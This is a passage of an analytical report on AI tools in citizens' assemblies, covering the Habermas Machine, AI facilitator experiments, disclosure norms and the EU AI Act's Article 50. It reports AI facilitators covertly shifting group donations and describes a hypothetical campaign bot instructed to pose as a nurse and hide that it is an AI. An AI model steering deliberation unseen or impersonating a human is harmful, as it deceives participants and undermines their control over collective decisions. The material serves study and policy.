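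An AI could also disclose how common its suggestion is. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) tested a writing tool that shows people how common an AI's answer is. Most of the 16 participants said the study had changed how they think about AI-generated text, and one said she had never thought about consensus before. In an assembly, a note such as "most AI models give this answer" might prompt members to look for other answers, but it might equally persuade them that this one must be right. Comments from 16 people aren't enough to show which is more likely.

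The people who combine the results need disclosure at least as much as the members do. If each assembly's report lists the model, its version and its instructions, a ministry can see that eighty of its hundred reports drew on the same source. It won't know which way that source leans, but organisers can find out by choosing some assemblies at random to work without AI. With twenty such assemblies and eighty others, chance would typically produce a gap of about 1.25 points between the two averages in the clinic example, so a shared lean of 5 points would be easy to detect.

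Within a single assembly, a simpler precaution is to have members write down their own views and reasons before they see anything from an AI. This preserves arguments that only one member would have made, and it lets the organisers compare members' initial views with what they say at the end. It won't help if members use a chatbot at home to write that first statement.

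## Tools that write a group's consensus statement

The Habermas Machine, the best-known consensus tool, has every member write an opinion before seeing anything from an AI. It then writes the text that the group will present as its own view.

Authorship means something different here than when an AI speaks as a member. If Alex makes a weak point in a discussion, the others can ignore it, and it remains Alex's point. But if an assembly sends the council a consensus statement that opens "We believe the clinic should stay open at weekends", the council will take each sentence as something the members thought, and probably as something they said to one another. A member who dislikes a sentence has to get it changed, or the council will attribute it to her. Hiding the AI would therefore mislead the council as well as the members.

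### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the system, which they built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It combines two language models. One writes statements, and a much smaller one predicts how members will rank them. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

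1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average length is 65 words.
2. The first model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. The second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the 16.
4. The software holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings, and the winner becomes a draft. It repeats this process to produce several drafts.
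5. The members rank the drafts themselves, and a real election picks a winner.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning draft.
7. The software uses the opinions, the critiques and the winning draft to produce revised drafts, which the members rank again.
8. The members choose between the winner of the first round and the winner of the second.

The members never talk to one another. Tessler and colleagues compare the system to a mediator who meets each party separately before proposing something everyone might accept.

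A small example shows how the simulated election works. Suppose five residents have written about their night clinic, and the first model has produced only three statements:

- A: Keep the clinic open every night.
- B: Keep it open on weekend nights and review the decision after a year.
- C: Close it at night and spend the money on ambulances.

| Member | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|
| Rosa | A, B, C |
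| Sam | A, B, C |
| Tom | B, A, C |
| Uma | C, B, A |
| Vera | C, B, A |

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Tom, Uma and Vera prefer B to A, and Rosa, Sam and Tom prefer B to C, so B wins both contests 3–2 and becomes the draft. If only first choices counted, B would come last, with one vote against two each for A and C. Sometimes no statement beats all the others, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, treating each chain as only as strong as its narrowest victory. The method also stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model has written all the candidates.

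However, all five votes are guesses. Suppose Vera would like the weekend compromise least, so her true ranking is C, A, B. A would then beat both B and C 3–2 and win, so one wrong guess about one member has changed the draft. Vera can't find this out, because she sees neither her predicted ranking nor the statements that lost. The real election in step 5 lets members choose only among the drafts that reach them.

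### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues recruited 5,734 adults in the UK. Of these, 2,473 supplied the system's training data, and the rest took part in several separate experiments. The comparison with human mediators involved 439 people in 75 groups. In each group, the researchers picked one person at random as mediator, trained that person to write group statements, and offered a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the AI's.

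Members preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but members still agreed with them more strongly after an adjustment for length. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat an experienced facilitator. But the system ran on Chinchilla, a model from 2022, and a current model would probably write better statements.

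Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. They saw no clear difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

The critiques improved the statements. In the three main experiments, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. People may simply like a text more after working on it, so Tessler and colleagues had 245 other people write critiques and then compare statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. The participants still preferred the statements that took account of the critiques.

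Members' opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of members on the larger side of a question minus the percentage on the smaller side, so a group split four to one scores 60 and one split three to two scores 20. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first main experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. There was no such rise among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions.

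This suggests that reading other people's views is not enough to produce the shift. But the 372 people also wrote no critiques and could not argue with one another, so the comparison doesn't show that the system does better than a conversation. Opinions converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement beat the AI's, so the AI may not be essential, and the procedure may be causing the shift.

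Minorities did better in the group statements than in the shifts in members' opinions. The majority grew in 29–32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority in 20–26%. Tessler and colleagues analyzed the statements with software that places a text on a line between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, apparently because dissenters' critiques had pulled the text toward their views.

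That result is good for minorities, but it concerns only the position a statement takes. A statement could move toward Uma's view that the clinic should close at night and still leave out her reason, which was ambulances. The measure is also rough, since the positions it gave to people's written opinions correlated at only 0.64 with how strongly they said they agreed.

Finally, 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population met online for an hour a week over three weeks, without the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear. Every group considered the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion tended to move in the same direction across groups. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, for example, rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers conclude that bias in the AI did not cause these shifts, because groups whose statements leaned further toward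 one side did not clearly move further that way. But the test's p value was 0.15, so it can't rule out a modest effect, which would matter if many assemblies used the same tool.

### What participants knew about the writer

Participants in the main experiments knew that an algorithm had generated the group statements, so their agreement didn't depend on concealment. An organiser can't use those experiments to argue that people will accept a consensus statement only if its source is hidden.

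The comparison with human mediators is harder to interpret. Each group saw one statement from the AI and one from the human, and Tessler and colleagues do not say in the article whether members knew which was which. If they didn't know, the 56% reflects only their judgment of the texts, not their reaction to a label. If they did know, it also reflects their attitudes to the writers. Algorithm aversion would then mean the AI's text was better than the figure suggests, and algorithm appreciation would mean it was worse. The figure does not show in either case that people prefer an AI mediator.

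To measure the label's effect, researchers would have to tell some groups that a statement came from an AI and tell others that the same statement came from a human. In Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, calls for this kind of research. He worries that people who think of an AI as neutral will examine its statements less critically. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in Science in May 2025 that participants may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as how it ranks statements.

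If they are right, labelling a consensus statement only as "written by AI" could make people trust it for a bad reason. Rosa might think that nobody's judgement influenced the text, when the developers decided what would count as a good statement.

### Endorsement without understanding

The developers trained the system to write statements that members would endorse, but people can endorse a statement without understanding one another. For example, Rosa and Uma disagree about closing the clinic, but both agree that "The clinic should serve the people who need it most." Rosa is thinking of patients who arrive at night, and Uma of people waiting for an ambulance. The statement would score well, but neither of them has learned why the other disagrees with her.

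Critics think the whole approach is flawed because participants interact only with a machine. Sætra doubts that they are deliberating at all, because disagreement and emotional reactions are how participants come to understand one another's values. He points out that the study measured agreement but not whether members came to respect or trust one another.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the system reduces members to supplying and rating text, and accuses the developers of misreading Habermas, who described consensus as "unattainable". On this reading, Habermas thought people who argue should be open to agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to impose their views. He also, on this reading, did not think a good argument has to end in agreement.

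The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes the more political objection that looking for the best point of agreement tends to ignore the competition for power between organised groups. If the hospital's owner wants to sell the building, a better-worded statement won't remove the conflict with the patients.

These objections draw on the theory, summarised in Carnegie Endowment (2026), that a collective decision gets its legitimacy from the quality of the reasoning behind it, and that adding up preferences is not enough. The sentence about "the people who need it most" adds up preferences quite well but contains no reasoning.

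The developers have accepted part of this criticism. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) reports that Tessler, at a public event in February 2025, called the approach "minimally deliberative" and suggested combining it with elements of traditional discussion. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, which Tessler and other developers presented that April, gives a fuller reply. It defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement may report that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and the developers intend it as nonbinding material for further discussion. They add that participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one.

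This is a good answer to the charge that the system can only produce false unity. A statement can describe a disagreement, and members can give every draft a low rating, so Palomo Hernández goes too far in claiming that the design rules out ending without an agreement. Still, the design favors a clear account of a disagreement only when the system predicts that members will like it. People's reports that they learned something also don't show that they understood one another. A better test would be for Rosa to explain Uma's reasons and for Uma to judge the explanation.

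*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) presents a newer tool meant to encourage what political scientists call losers' consent, which means that people who don't get the outcome they wanted still accept it as legitimate. An AI interviews people about their backgrounds and predicts their support for a policy. Participants can then explore a display of how other people's experiences relate to their views, from strong support to strong opposition. The researchers tried the tool on workplace policies with 181 online workers, and randomly varied who had the interview and who saw the display. *Habermolt*, by contrast, uses AI representatives and leaves less for members to do themselves. Pol.is, the opinion-mapping platform, is already in use. The Carnegie Endowment expects the democratic gains from AI to remain partial and fragile unless people also do slower work, such as building public platforms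 that don't depend on private vendors.

### What there is to disclose

A council that sees "written by AI" on a statement still doesn't know why it is reading this statement instead of another that could have been written from the same opinions. The steps of the Habermas Machine suggest what else the organisers should reveal.

Organisers should first explain the system's objective. An earlier version could aim either for the highest average approval or for the approval of the most dissatisfied member, and these aims can lead to different statements. In the clinic example, B came last on first choices but won every head-to-head vote. Organisers could explain the rule in one sentence: "The software chose the statement that it predicted would do best in head-to-head votes among you." They should also mention that the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so if all five residents are wrong about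 what a nurse costs, their statement may repeat the mistake.

The rejected candidates matter because each draft is chosen from 16 statements and members never see the other 15. Reading all 15 would take too long, so organisers could show only the runner-up and the statement that the software predicted the least satisfied members would like best. Uma and Vera would then see C and could ask for it to go to the real vote. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* also proposes showing members the system's predictions so that they can correct them. Vera could then have corrected the mistake about her ranking.

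An average for dissent, such as 0.36, helps a researcher compare systems, but Uma can't learn from it what happened to her point about ambulances. She needs to see whether the final text met each request in the critiques. The council needs to know how many members endorsed the statement and what the others objected to.

Members should also be able to trace each sentence back to the contributions it came from. If a sentence has no source, the AI may have invented an opinion, or it may have found a compromise that nobody had thought of. A new compromise would be valuable, so instead of deleting such sentences automatically, the organisers could mark them as the AI's proposals and have members vote on them separately. Because members write in private, the links should lead to numbered opinions without names. A link shows only that a sentence resembles a contribution, so the contributor should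 be able to say whether the sentence keeps her meaning.

Tracing matters more in larger groups, because nobody can check a summary of a thousand opinions by reading them all. The developers suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would form a hundred tables of ten, and the system would write a statement for each table, then combine those statements ten at a time. Residents could check their table's statement against its ten opinions, then trace it through the combined statements.

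### Whether endorsement makes the text theirs

Groups often adopt texts they didn't write. A trade union votes on a resolution that a committee drafted, and two business partners sign a contract that a lawyer wrote. The contract binds them although neither could have written it, so AI authorship alone doesn't prevent a statement from becoming the group's. Members make a text their own by adopting it, provided they understand it, know how it came about, and have a real chance to change or reject it.

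The experiments met these conditions only in part. Members knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, and their critiques changed the result. But they didn't see the losing candidates, and their final choice was between two statements by the same system. Members "endorsed" a statement by rating on a survey scale how far they personally agreed with it, and no council was waiting to act on it. When asked which text best expressed their current view, members chose the final group statement in two thirds of the rounds and their own original opinion in the rest.

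Even full endorsement can make only some kinds of sentence true. If the five residents knowingly adopt "we want the clinic to stay open on weekend nights", that becomes their position, because a group takes a position by agreeing to it. But "After discussing the costs, we concluded that a second nurse was worth the money" reports something that happened. If the residents wrote privately and never discussed a nurse, that sentence is false even if all five sign it, and the council would be wrong to treat it as a record of the group's reasoning. Organisers could avoid the problem by having the AI draft only the positions and printing the members' own reasons beneath them.

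A four-to-one vote also doesn't make a text the view of the fifth member, Uma. She may accept the result as fair and still not believe what the statement says. A statement that begins "Four of the five of us believe" would let her accept the result without endorsing the view.

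## AI facilitators: steering and the norms proposed for them

A consensus tool produces a text, and members can object to sentences they dislike. A facilitator influences the conversation before any text exists, by choosing whom to call on next, which remarks to include in a summary, and when to ask whether everyone agrees.

Members trust a facilitator to do this without favouring a side. If Rosa keeps arguing for an all-night clinic, the others know where she stands and Uma can answer her. But if the facilitator leaves Uma's point about ambulances out of its summary, Uma has no argument to answer, and the others will probably take the summary as a fair record. Five members' biases may also partly cancel out, but a group usually has only one facilitator.

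Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, distinguish two kinds of intervention by a facilitator. Process interventions organise the discussion, for instance by keeping time, inviting quiet members to speak or summarising. Content interventions add the facilitator's own facts, judgements or recommendations. An experiment with real money suggests that a facilitator can steer a group even if it keeps to process interventions.

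### Dividing money among charities

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 experiment in which 879 people divided donations in groups of three. In each of three rounds, members privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then privately divided it again. The researchers donated $7,200 according to the final divisions, giving more weight to groups whose members agreed more closely.

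The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three language models given only a short instruction to help the group agree on a division. In the second, 675 people each took part in one round without a facilitator and two with different AI facilitators, in random order. One facilitator mainly summarised. The other looked for common problems, such as one person dominating or everyone agreeing without giving reasons, and mostly responded with questions. Both were told to be neutral and not to introduce their own ideas.

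| Second experiment | No facilitator | Summarising AI | Questioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in agreement, on a 100-point scale | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| "I felt heard and understood", out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Members' messages per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality between members (variance in number of messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Words written by the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
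| Words written by the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. There was little room for improvement, since members ended in complete agreement in at least half of the rounds without a facilitator.

When participants compared all three rounds at the end, they still favoured the rounds with an AI facilitator. Those who said the outcome mattered to them were especially unlikely to prefer having no facilitator. But their ratings straight after each round show no such preference. Satisfaction averaged 4.5 out of 5 in all three versions, and people felt, if anything, slightly less heard with an AI. Parisi and colleagues also write that participants trusted the process more with a facilitator, but their survey had no question about trust, so that claim seems to rest on the final preferences and comments.

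Many of those comments praised the AI for including everyone. The researchers counted this theme 90 times among people who preferred the summarising facilitator and 106 times among those who preferred the questioning one. The transcripts don't support this praise, because members sent slightly fewer messages than before and the messages were about as unevenly distributed. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That name may be too strong, since someone can reasonably feel included when the facilitator asks for her view, even if she would have spoken anyway. But an organiser who relied on the comments would wrongly conclude that quiet members had spoken more.

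### Where the money moved

The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. For a town dividing $1 million, 5.5 points would be $55,000. This shift did not show up in the agreement scores, because a group can agree just as closely on 25% as on 30%.

The exact size of the shift is uncertain. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis as a main test, and with nine charities and two facilitators, they had 18 chances to find a difference. The p values for this charity were below 0.001, low enough to survive a correction for 18 comparisons. But only about 75 groups discussed each charity under each condition, and if the test treated the three members of a group as independent, it overstated the evidence. The largest of 18 estimates is also likely to be too high. The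 researchers report that a facilitator in the first experiment raised donations to an animal charity, but this evidence is weaker because that experiment had no rounds without a facilitator for comparison.

Parisi and colleagues suspect that facilitators steer by restating members' proposals, which can make an unusual proposal seem more prominent and legitimate. In one discussion of two animal charities and a charity that houses orphans, one member proposed a split of 40/40/20. Another wanted to give everything to the animal charities but offered to change. The facilitator repeated both proposals, later asked whether the group would be comfortable with 50/50/0, and had the members confirm one by one. The group reached this decision in under three minutes. The facilitator may not have caused the decision, since the first member had meanwhile offered to go to 50/50, but it turned a tentative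 idea into the proposal that members were asked to confirm.

A facilitator can also steer by making a mistake. In another discussion, a member called Swan wanted 20% for a rainforest charity and repeated this near the end. The facilitator entered 40% for Swan when it averaged the group's proposals. The error moved about seven percentage points in the average from aid for Sudan to the rainforest charity. Time ran out four seconds after the facilitator posted the result, so nobody could correct it.

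Restating proposals is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the larger shift came from the facilitator that mostly asked questions. It most often judged that the group was agreeing too early or without giving reasons. Asking for reasons might reduce support for a charity that people had chosen on instinct, so part of the shift could reflect better thinking. The experiment can't show whether it did. It also had no human facilitators, so it doesn't show whether a person would have moved the money less.

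### Why members couldn't have noticed

The participants knew that the facilitator was an AI. The researchers notified them whenever a language model was present, and the survey asked about "the LLM mediator". But participants saw only names such as "Facilitator 1", so they did not learn which kind of facilitator they had. Telling them that the facilitator was an AI, without explaining its method, did not prevent the shift in how money was allocated.

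The steering, like a lean shared across assemblies, shows up only when the averages of many groups with the AI are compared with those of many groups without it. A member sees only one discussion, and each question and summary in it may seem reasonable.

Reading the charity facilitators' instructions wouldn't have helped much either, because they told the AI to be neutral. Unlike the instructions that put people on their guard in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, they didn't name a position to argue for. If the facilitators' effect was unintended, the operator could have disclosed everything he knew without warning anyone about it.

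### When a facilitator does draw people out

Alsobay and colleagues found a more solid gain in participation. They had 281 groups of five choose a host city for a sporting event. The full set of facts favoured one city, but each member received only some of the facts, which favoured another, so members had to share what they knew to find the best choice. Each group had no help, a written reminder to share information, an untrained human facilitator or GPT-4o as facilitator, and members knew which of these they had.

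Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of groups with the AI, compared with 47% of those with a human facilitator and 39% of those without help. One likely reason is that the AI addressed particular members in 68% of its messages, while human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs. Some people welcomed this, but others felt pressured or singled out, and groups rated the AI as more distracting than the human facilitators.

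The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. Groups chose the best city 23% of the time with an AI facilitator, 30% with a human one and 31% with none, and these differences could be due to chance. People also tended to prefer whatever facilitation they had just experienced, including none, which is another reason not to judge a facilitator by its popularity.

A later experiment did find better decisions with an AI facilitator. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a similar task, choosing the best of three job candidates. The AI, which wasn't given the correct answer, spoke only when it judged it useful to summarize, nudge a quiet member or challenge an early consensus. All three members chose correctly in 56.5% of the groups with the AI and 32.6% of those without it.

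Differences between the tasks may explain the contrast. Members choosing a city all began with facts that favoured the same wrong answer. Those choosing a candidate began with different favourites, which gave them more reason to question one another. Córdova and colleagues also counted a group as correct only if it was unanimous. The AI made unanimity much more likely, so it may have helped partly by getting people to settle on one candidate. Neither result is much of a guide to choices with no correct answer, such as whether to spend money on a clinic or on ambulances.

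### Private help before and during a discussion

In half of the AI-facilitated groups that Córdova and colleagues studied, the facilitator wrote to everyone. In the other half, each member had a private facilitator whose messages the others couldn't see. Both versions produced correct decisions in 26 of 46 groups, but people rated the private one lower on seven of eight questions. Some disliked that members got different messages and wished that everyone could see them all.

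Other private help takes place entirely outside the conversation. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had 1,173 people discuss a public policy in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons, their knowledge and assumptions, and how an opponent might argue. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The discussion involved no AI, and the participants knew this.

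The quality of discussion was 0.31 SD higher after the chatbot than after the video, and 0.27 SD higher than after unaided reflection. This means that about 62% of the groups that had used the chatbot scored above the median control group. Groups whose members disagreed at the start benefited, but the others showed no clear gain. The researchers used the same language model to guide the reflection and to grade the discussions, so the grades may have been biased towards the kind of reasoning that the chatbot encouraged. However, comparisons with another model and with human ratings of 108 messages supported the grades.

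The chatbot seems to have changed when people reconsidered, but not how far their views moved overall. During the reflection stage, 30% of those who used it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, people had moved about as far on average, and in the same direction, in all three versions. This is reassuring about the three policies studied, but Li and colleagues still warn that a supposedly neutral AI could steer opinion, and they call for open prompts and further audits.

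An AI can also suggest wording during the discussion. In October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues paired 1,574 people who disagreed about gun regulation (*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, 2023). In some pairs, GPT-3 privately offered one person more polite or understanding ways to phrase a message. That person could send a suggestion, edit it or keep the original. People who received suggestions accepted about two thirds of them. The conversations improved mainly for their partners, and views on gun policy did not systematically change.

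Suggestions can also affect who talks to whom. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, let 711 people move between small discussion groups while an AI suggested messages. The groups became less divided by opinion when the suggestions took account of the other members' views, but the division stayed much the same when they reflected only the user's own stance. This design choice, which members couldn't see, affected who ended up in a group together even though many people used few suggestions or none.

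### Whether the person helped should tell the others

Whether a participant should disclose an AI's help depends on what the others are relying on. If she answered an AI's questions before a meeting, the help was much like a talk with a friend, and her reasons are still her own, so she has little need to announce it. But if the AI gave her a figure she hasn't checked or an argument she can't defend, she should tell the others.

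Rephrased messages are harder to judge. One form of rephrasing that Argyle and colleagues tested acknowledges how much the other person cares about the issue. The recipient may think that his opponent worked to understand him when she only clicked on a suggestion, though she did choose to send it. Telling him about the AI would correct this but might make him trust her less. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes research in which people took AI involvement as a sign of low effort and insincerity.

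If each member has to disclose her own use of AI, that loss of trust falls on people who need help with the language or find it hard to write. Organisers could instead offer everyone the same tool and announce that members may use it to word their messages. In the games Dvorak and colleagues ran, people treated partners who might have used an AI about as well as partners they knew to be human. Members should still answer honestly if someone asks whether they used the tool. Organisers should explain what it is designed to do, since a member can't disclose a design choice she doesn't know about.

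A different problem arises when an AI tells the group something from its private conversation with a member. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) recommends letting the member first review, change or withhold it, because the AI may simplify her position or reveal more than she wanted.

### What a facilitator should disclose

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) proposes that AI in deliberation should preserve people's agency, encourage mutual respect, promote equality and support active citizenship without replacing it. It treats transparency as a means to these ends, because a system could openly explain how it works and still manipulate people. A system could also follow more specific rules and still manipulate people, but each rule can prevent a particular problem.

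The simplest proposed norm is that a facilitator should say that it is an AI, so that members don't think a person is watching over them. The experiments by Parisi and Alsobay show that a facilitator that is openly an AI can be popular and draw out information, so it doesn't need to pass as human to be useful. *Waiting for Pepper* (Savini, 2026) is a human facilitator's account of six sessions in which a humanoid robot took part openly as an equal member. The robot's pauses of five to fifteen seconds seemed to give the group time to think. The study had 24 participants and no comparison sessions, so it describes openness working in practice but doesn't measure its effect. The main objections to this norm are that people may too readily trust a machine to be neutral, and that some may stay away from an AI-led event.

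Members should also know who commissioned the facilitator. If the hospital's owner pays for the discussion about the clinic, members have reason to look closely at how the facilitator frames the options. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers, recommends recording who is appointed as facilitator and why. Parisi and colleagues warn that AI facilitators could come to serve the organisers more than the group, but their experiments didn't test whether naming the organiser prevents this. Naming the commissioner can also mislead. People who dislike the council may distrust a fair facilitator, and "commissioned by the council" doesn't reveal which company wrote the instructions.

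Publishing the facilitator's instructions would let members and outsiders check them for unfair aims or missing safeguards. This is feasible, since Li and colleagues published their chatbot's full prompt. But members can exploit the instructions. For example, they can repeat an extreme number if they know the facilitator restates every number proposed, or two allies can stage a disagreement if they know it challenges quick agreement. Organisers could explain the general rules beforehand and publish the full text after the decision, but members would then learn of any problem too late to object during the discussion.

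People also learn little from the instructions unless the organisers name the model. In the first charity experiment, all three models had the same short prompt, but Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote about 226 words per discussion and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 539, more than four times as many as the three people in its groups wrote together.

An AI facilitator should never claim personal experience, because "I know what it's like to wait for an ambulance" is false testimony when an AI writes it. The AI facilitators in the charity experiments were popular even though their instructions gave them no life story. Human facilitators sometimes use a story to put people at ease, and an AI that can't do so may seem cold. It could quote a real patient's published account and name the source, but choosing which patient to quote would be a way to steer the group.

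### Checking for steering

A log of the discussion and the AI's interventions lets someone investigate a complaint. With a log, Swan could show that the facilitator had entered the wrong number. *Deciding how to respond* also recommends keeping a structured record of arguments and counterarguments. Alsobay and colleagues released all 14,343 messages from their experiment, along with the AI's requests and responses, so keeping such records is practical. The objection is privacy, since a resident may not describe her illness if she expects strangers to read about it. Organisers could restrict access and delete personal details, but that would make independent checks harder. An AI's recorded reasons are also of limited use, because they may not explain what it did.

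Logs of single discussions can't reveal a small, consistent shift, so someone has to compare randomly chosen groups with and without the facilitator, as for a shared lean across assemblies. The number of groups needed in each version, for an 80% chance of detecting a shift, is approximately

2 × (2.8 × standard deviation between groups / shift)²

Suppose the share of a budget that groups give to a clinic typically varies by 15 points. Detecting a shift of 5.5 points would then take about 117 groups in each version, and a shift half that size would take about 470. One assembly with five tables has too few groups for this, so the supplier or a public body would have to run the test beforehand. Even then, a facilitator that passed a test about clinics might still steer a discussion about housing.

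An easier check is to look for unequal treatment. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) suggests asking whether an AI is harsher on some ideas, or translates or rewrites some groups' contributions more than others'. Organisers could also take an old transcript, swap the names of the two sides, and see whether the AI summarises them differently. Such checks wouldn't catch every kind of steering. The hardest question is what to do when a test finds that a facilitator shifted a group's decision, since getting people to examine their reasons should sometimes change what they decide. People still have to judge whether the shift came about fairly, because the test only measures its size.

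### Appealing to a human, or declining the AI

Members need a person who can correct a summary, pause the AI or reopen a decision. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* acknowledges that an AI mediator's opacity and unpredictability can undermine the legitimacy of its output, and members could raise their doubts with a human who has authority over it. The argument for this rule relies more on accountability than on evidence, since none of the facilitation experiments tested letting members appeal to a person. The rule also brings back some of the expense that AI is meant to avoid. Alsobay and colleagues found that professional facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day. One person could oversee several tables, but might then approve whatever the AI does without having followed the discussion.

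The right to decline can apply to a single intervention or to the facilitator as a whole. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation* proposes that teams should be able to accept, postpone or dismiss what an AI offers, and to tell whether it is summarising, translating, advising or challenging. This would help people who find an AI facilitator intrusive, such as the participant in the charity experiment who complained that it disrupted their natural flow of thinking. But a group may dismiss the help it most needs. If four of five members have just agreed, they will be tempted to skip a challenge to their agreement, and the fifth, who has doubts, may be the only one who wanted to hear it.

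Declining an AI facilitator altogether is harder in a group than in a private chat, because one member's refusal affects everyone at the table. Organisers could offer a table with a human facilitator, as long as choosing it doesn't put members at a disadvantage and every table has the same say in the final decision. But if the members who distrust AI all move to that table, the others will lose the people most likely to question what the AI is doing.

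## Disclosure rules in law and on platforms

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required AI facilitators to disclose that they are AI. The article doesn't require a campaign's AI to reveal what the campaign told it to achieve, even though labelling it as an AI seems to do little on its own to reduce its influence.

### What Article 50 requires

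The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If a council buys a facilitation program, the supplier is the provider and the council is the deployer. If the council builds and uses its own program, it is both provider and deployer.

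Providers must design any AI that interacts directly with people to inform them, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. Providers may omit the notice if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or if the law authorises the system for investigating crime.

Under a separate duty, deployers must disclose that an AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public about a matter of public interest. The duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

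The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how the Commission reads these rules. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission wants to limit the exception for obvious cases to those where there is "almost no doubt left" that the other party is an AI. A provider can't claim the exception on the grounds that everybody has heard of chatbots. It also can't claim the exception for a system open to the general public if the users include people to whom the AI would be less obvious, such as children or some older people.

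The notice must also be specific, such as "You are interacting with an AI system". A sentence in the terms of use is not enough, nor is the word "assistant". *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, an explanation from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives "I am a digital assistant" as an example of a notice that is too vague. The AI must also disclose what it is whenever somebody asks. The Commission therefore already expects the plain answer that *Disclosure By Design* proposed as a minimum.

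Anyone can complain to the national authority that enforces the Act. A provider or deployer that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or, if it is a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### Who must act when a bot posts in a forum

Interaction is direct when a person and an AI can respond to each other with no one in between. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, a legal commentary, concludes that a single exchange is enough, so a social media bot that replies once to one user is covered. The European Commission lists bots on social networks among its examples.

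A forum that only hosts what others post has no duty under Article 50. The bot's provider has to make sure that the bot identifies itself as an AI. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to keep any labels that come with the content.

If a campaign to sell the clinic's building develops its own bot and runs it in a town forum, the campaign is the provider and must build in the notice. It would also be the provider if it trained an existing system on new data and ran the result under its own name.

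The law is less clear if the campaign rents a ready-made AI and instructs it to pose as a nurse. The supplier is then the provider, and should have designed the AI to disclose itself. The campaign is only a deployer, and the rule on direct interaction doesn't apply to deployers. If the campaign's instructions override the supplier's notice, it is uncertain which of them has broken that rule. The definition of a provider also fits secret bots badly, because it covers someone who puts a system into use under their own name. A campaign that hides its bot could argue that it hasn't done this and so isn't a provider, though a court might refuse to let it benefit from its own secrecy.

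The duty on published text closes part of this gap, because it applies to the campaign as deployer. Text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of readers can see it, and public services are a matter of public interest. A substantial post about the clinic in an open forum would therefore seem to need a label, but the same post in a small private group would not.

The campaign could avoid this duty by having someone with relevant knowledge review each post and at least check the facts. Readers should also be able to find out who holds editorial responsibility. The r/ChangeMyView experiment took place before the rules applied, but it would probably have failed this test because its researchers were anonymous and screened the replies for harm rather than for accuracy.

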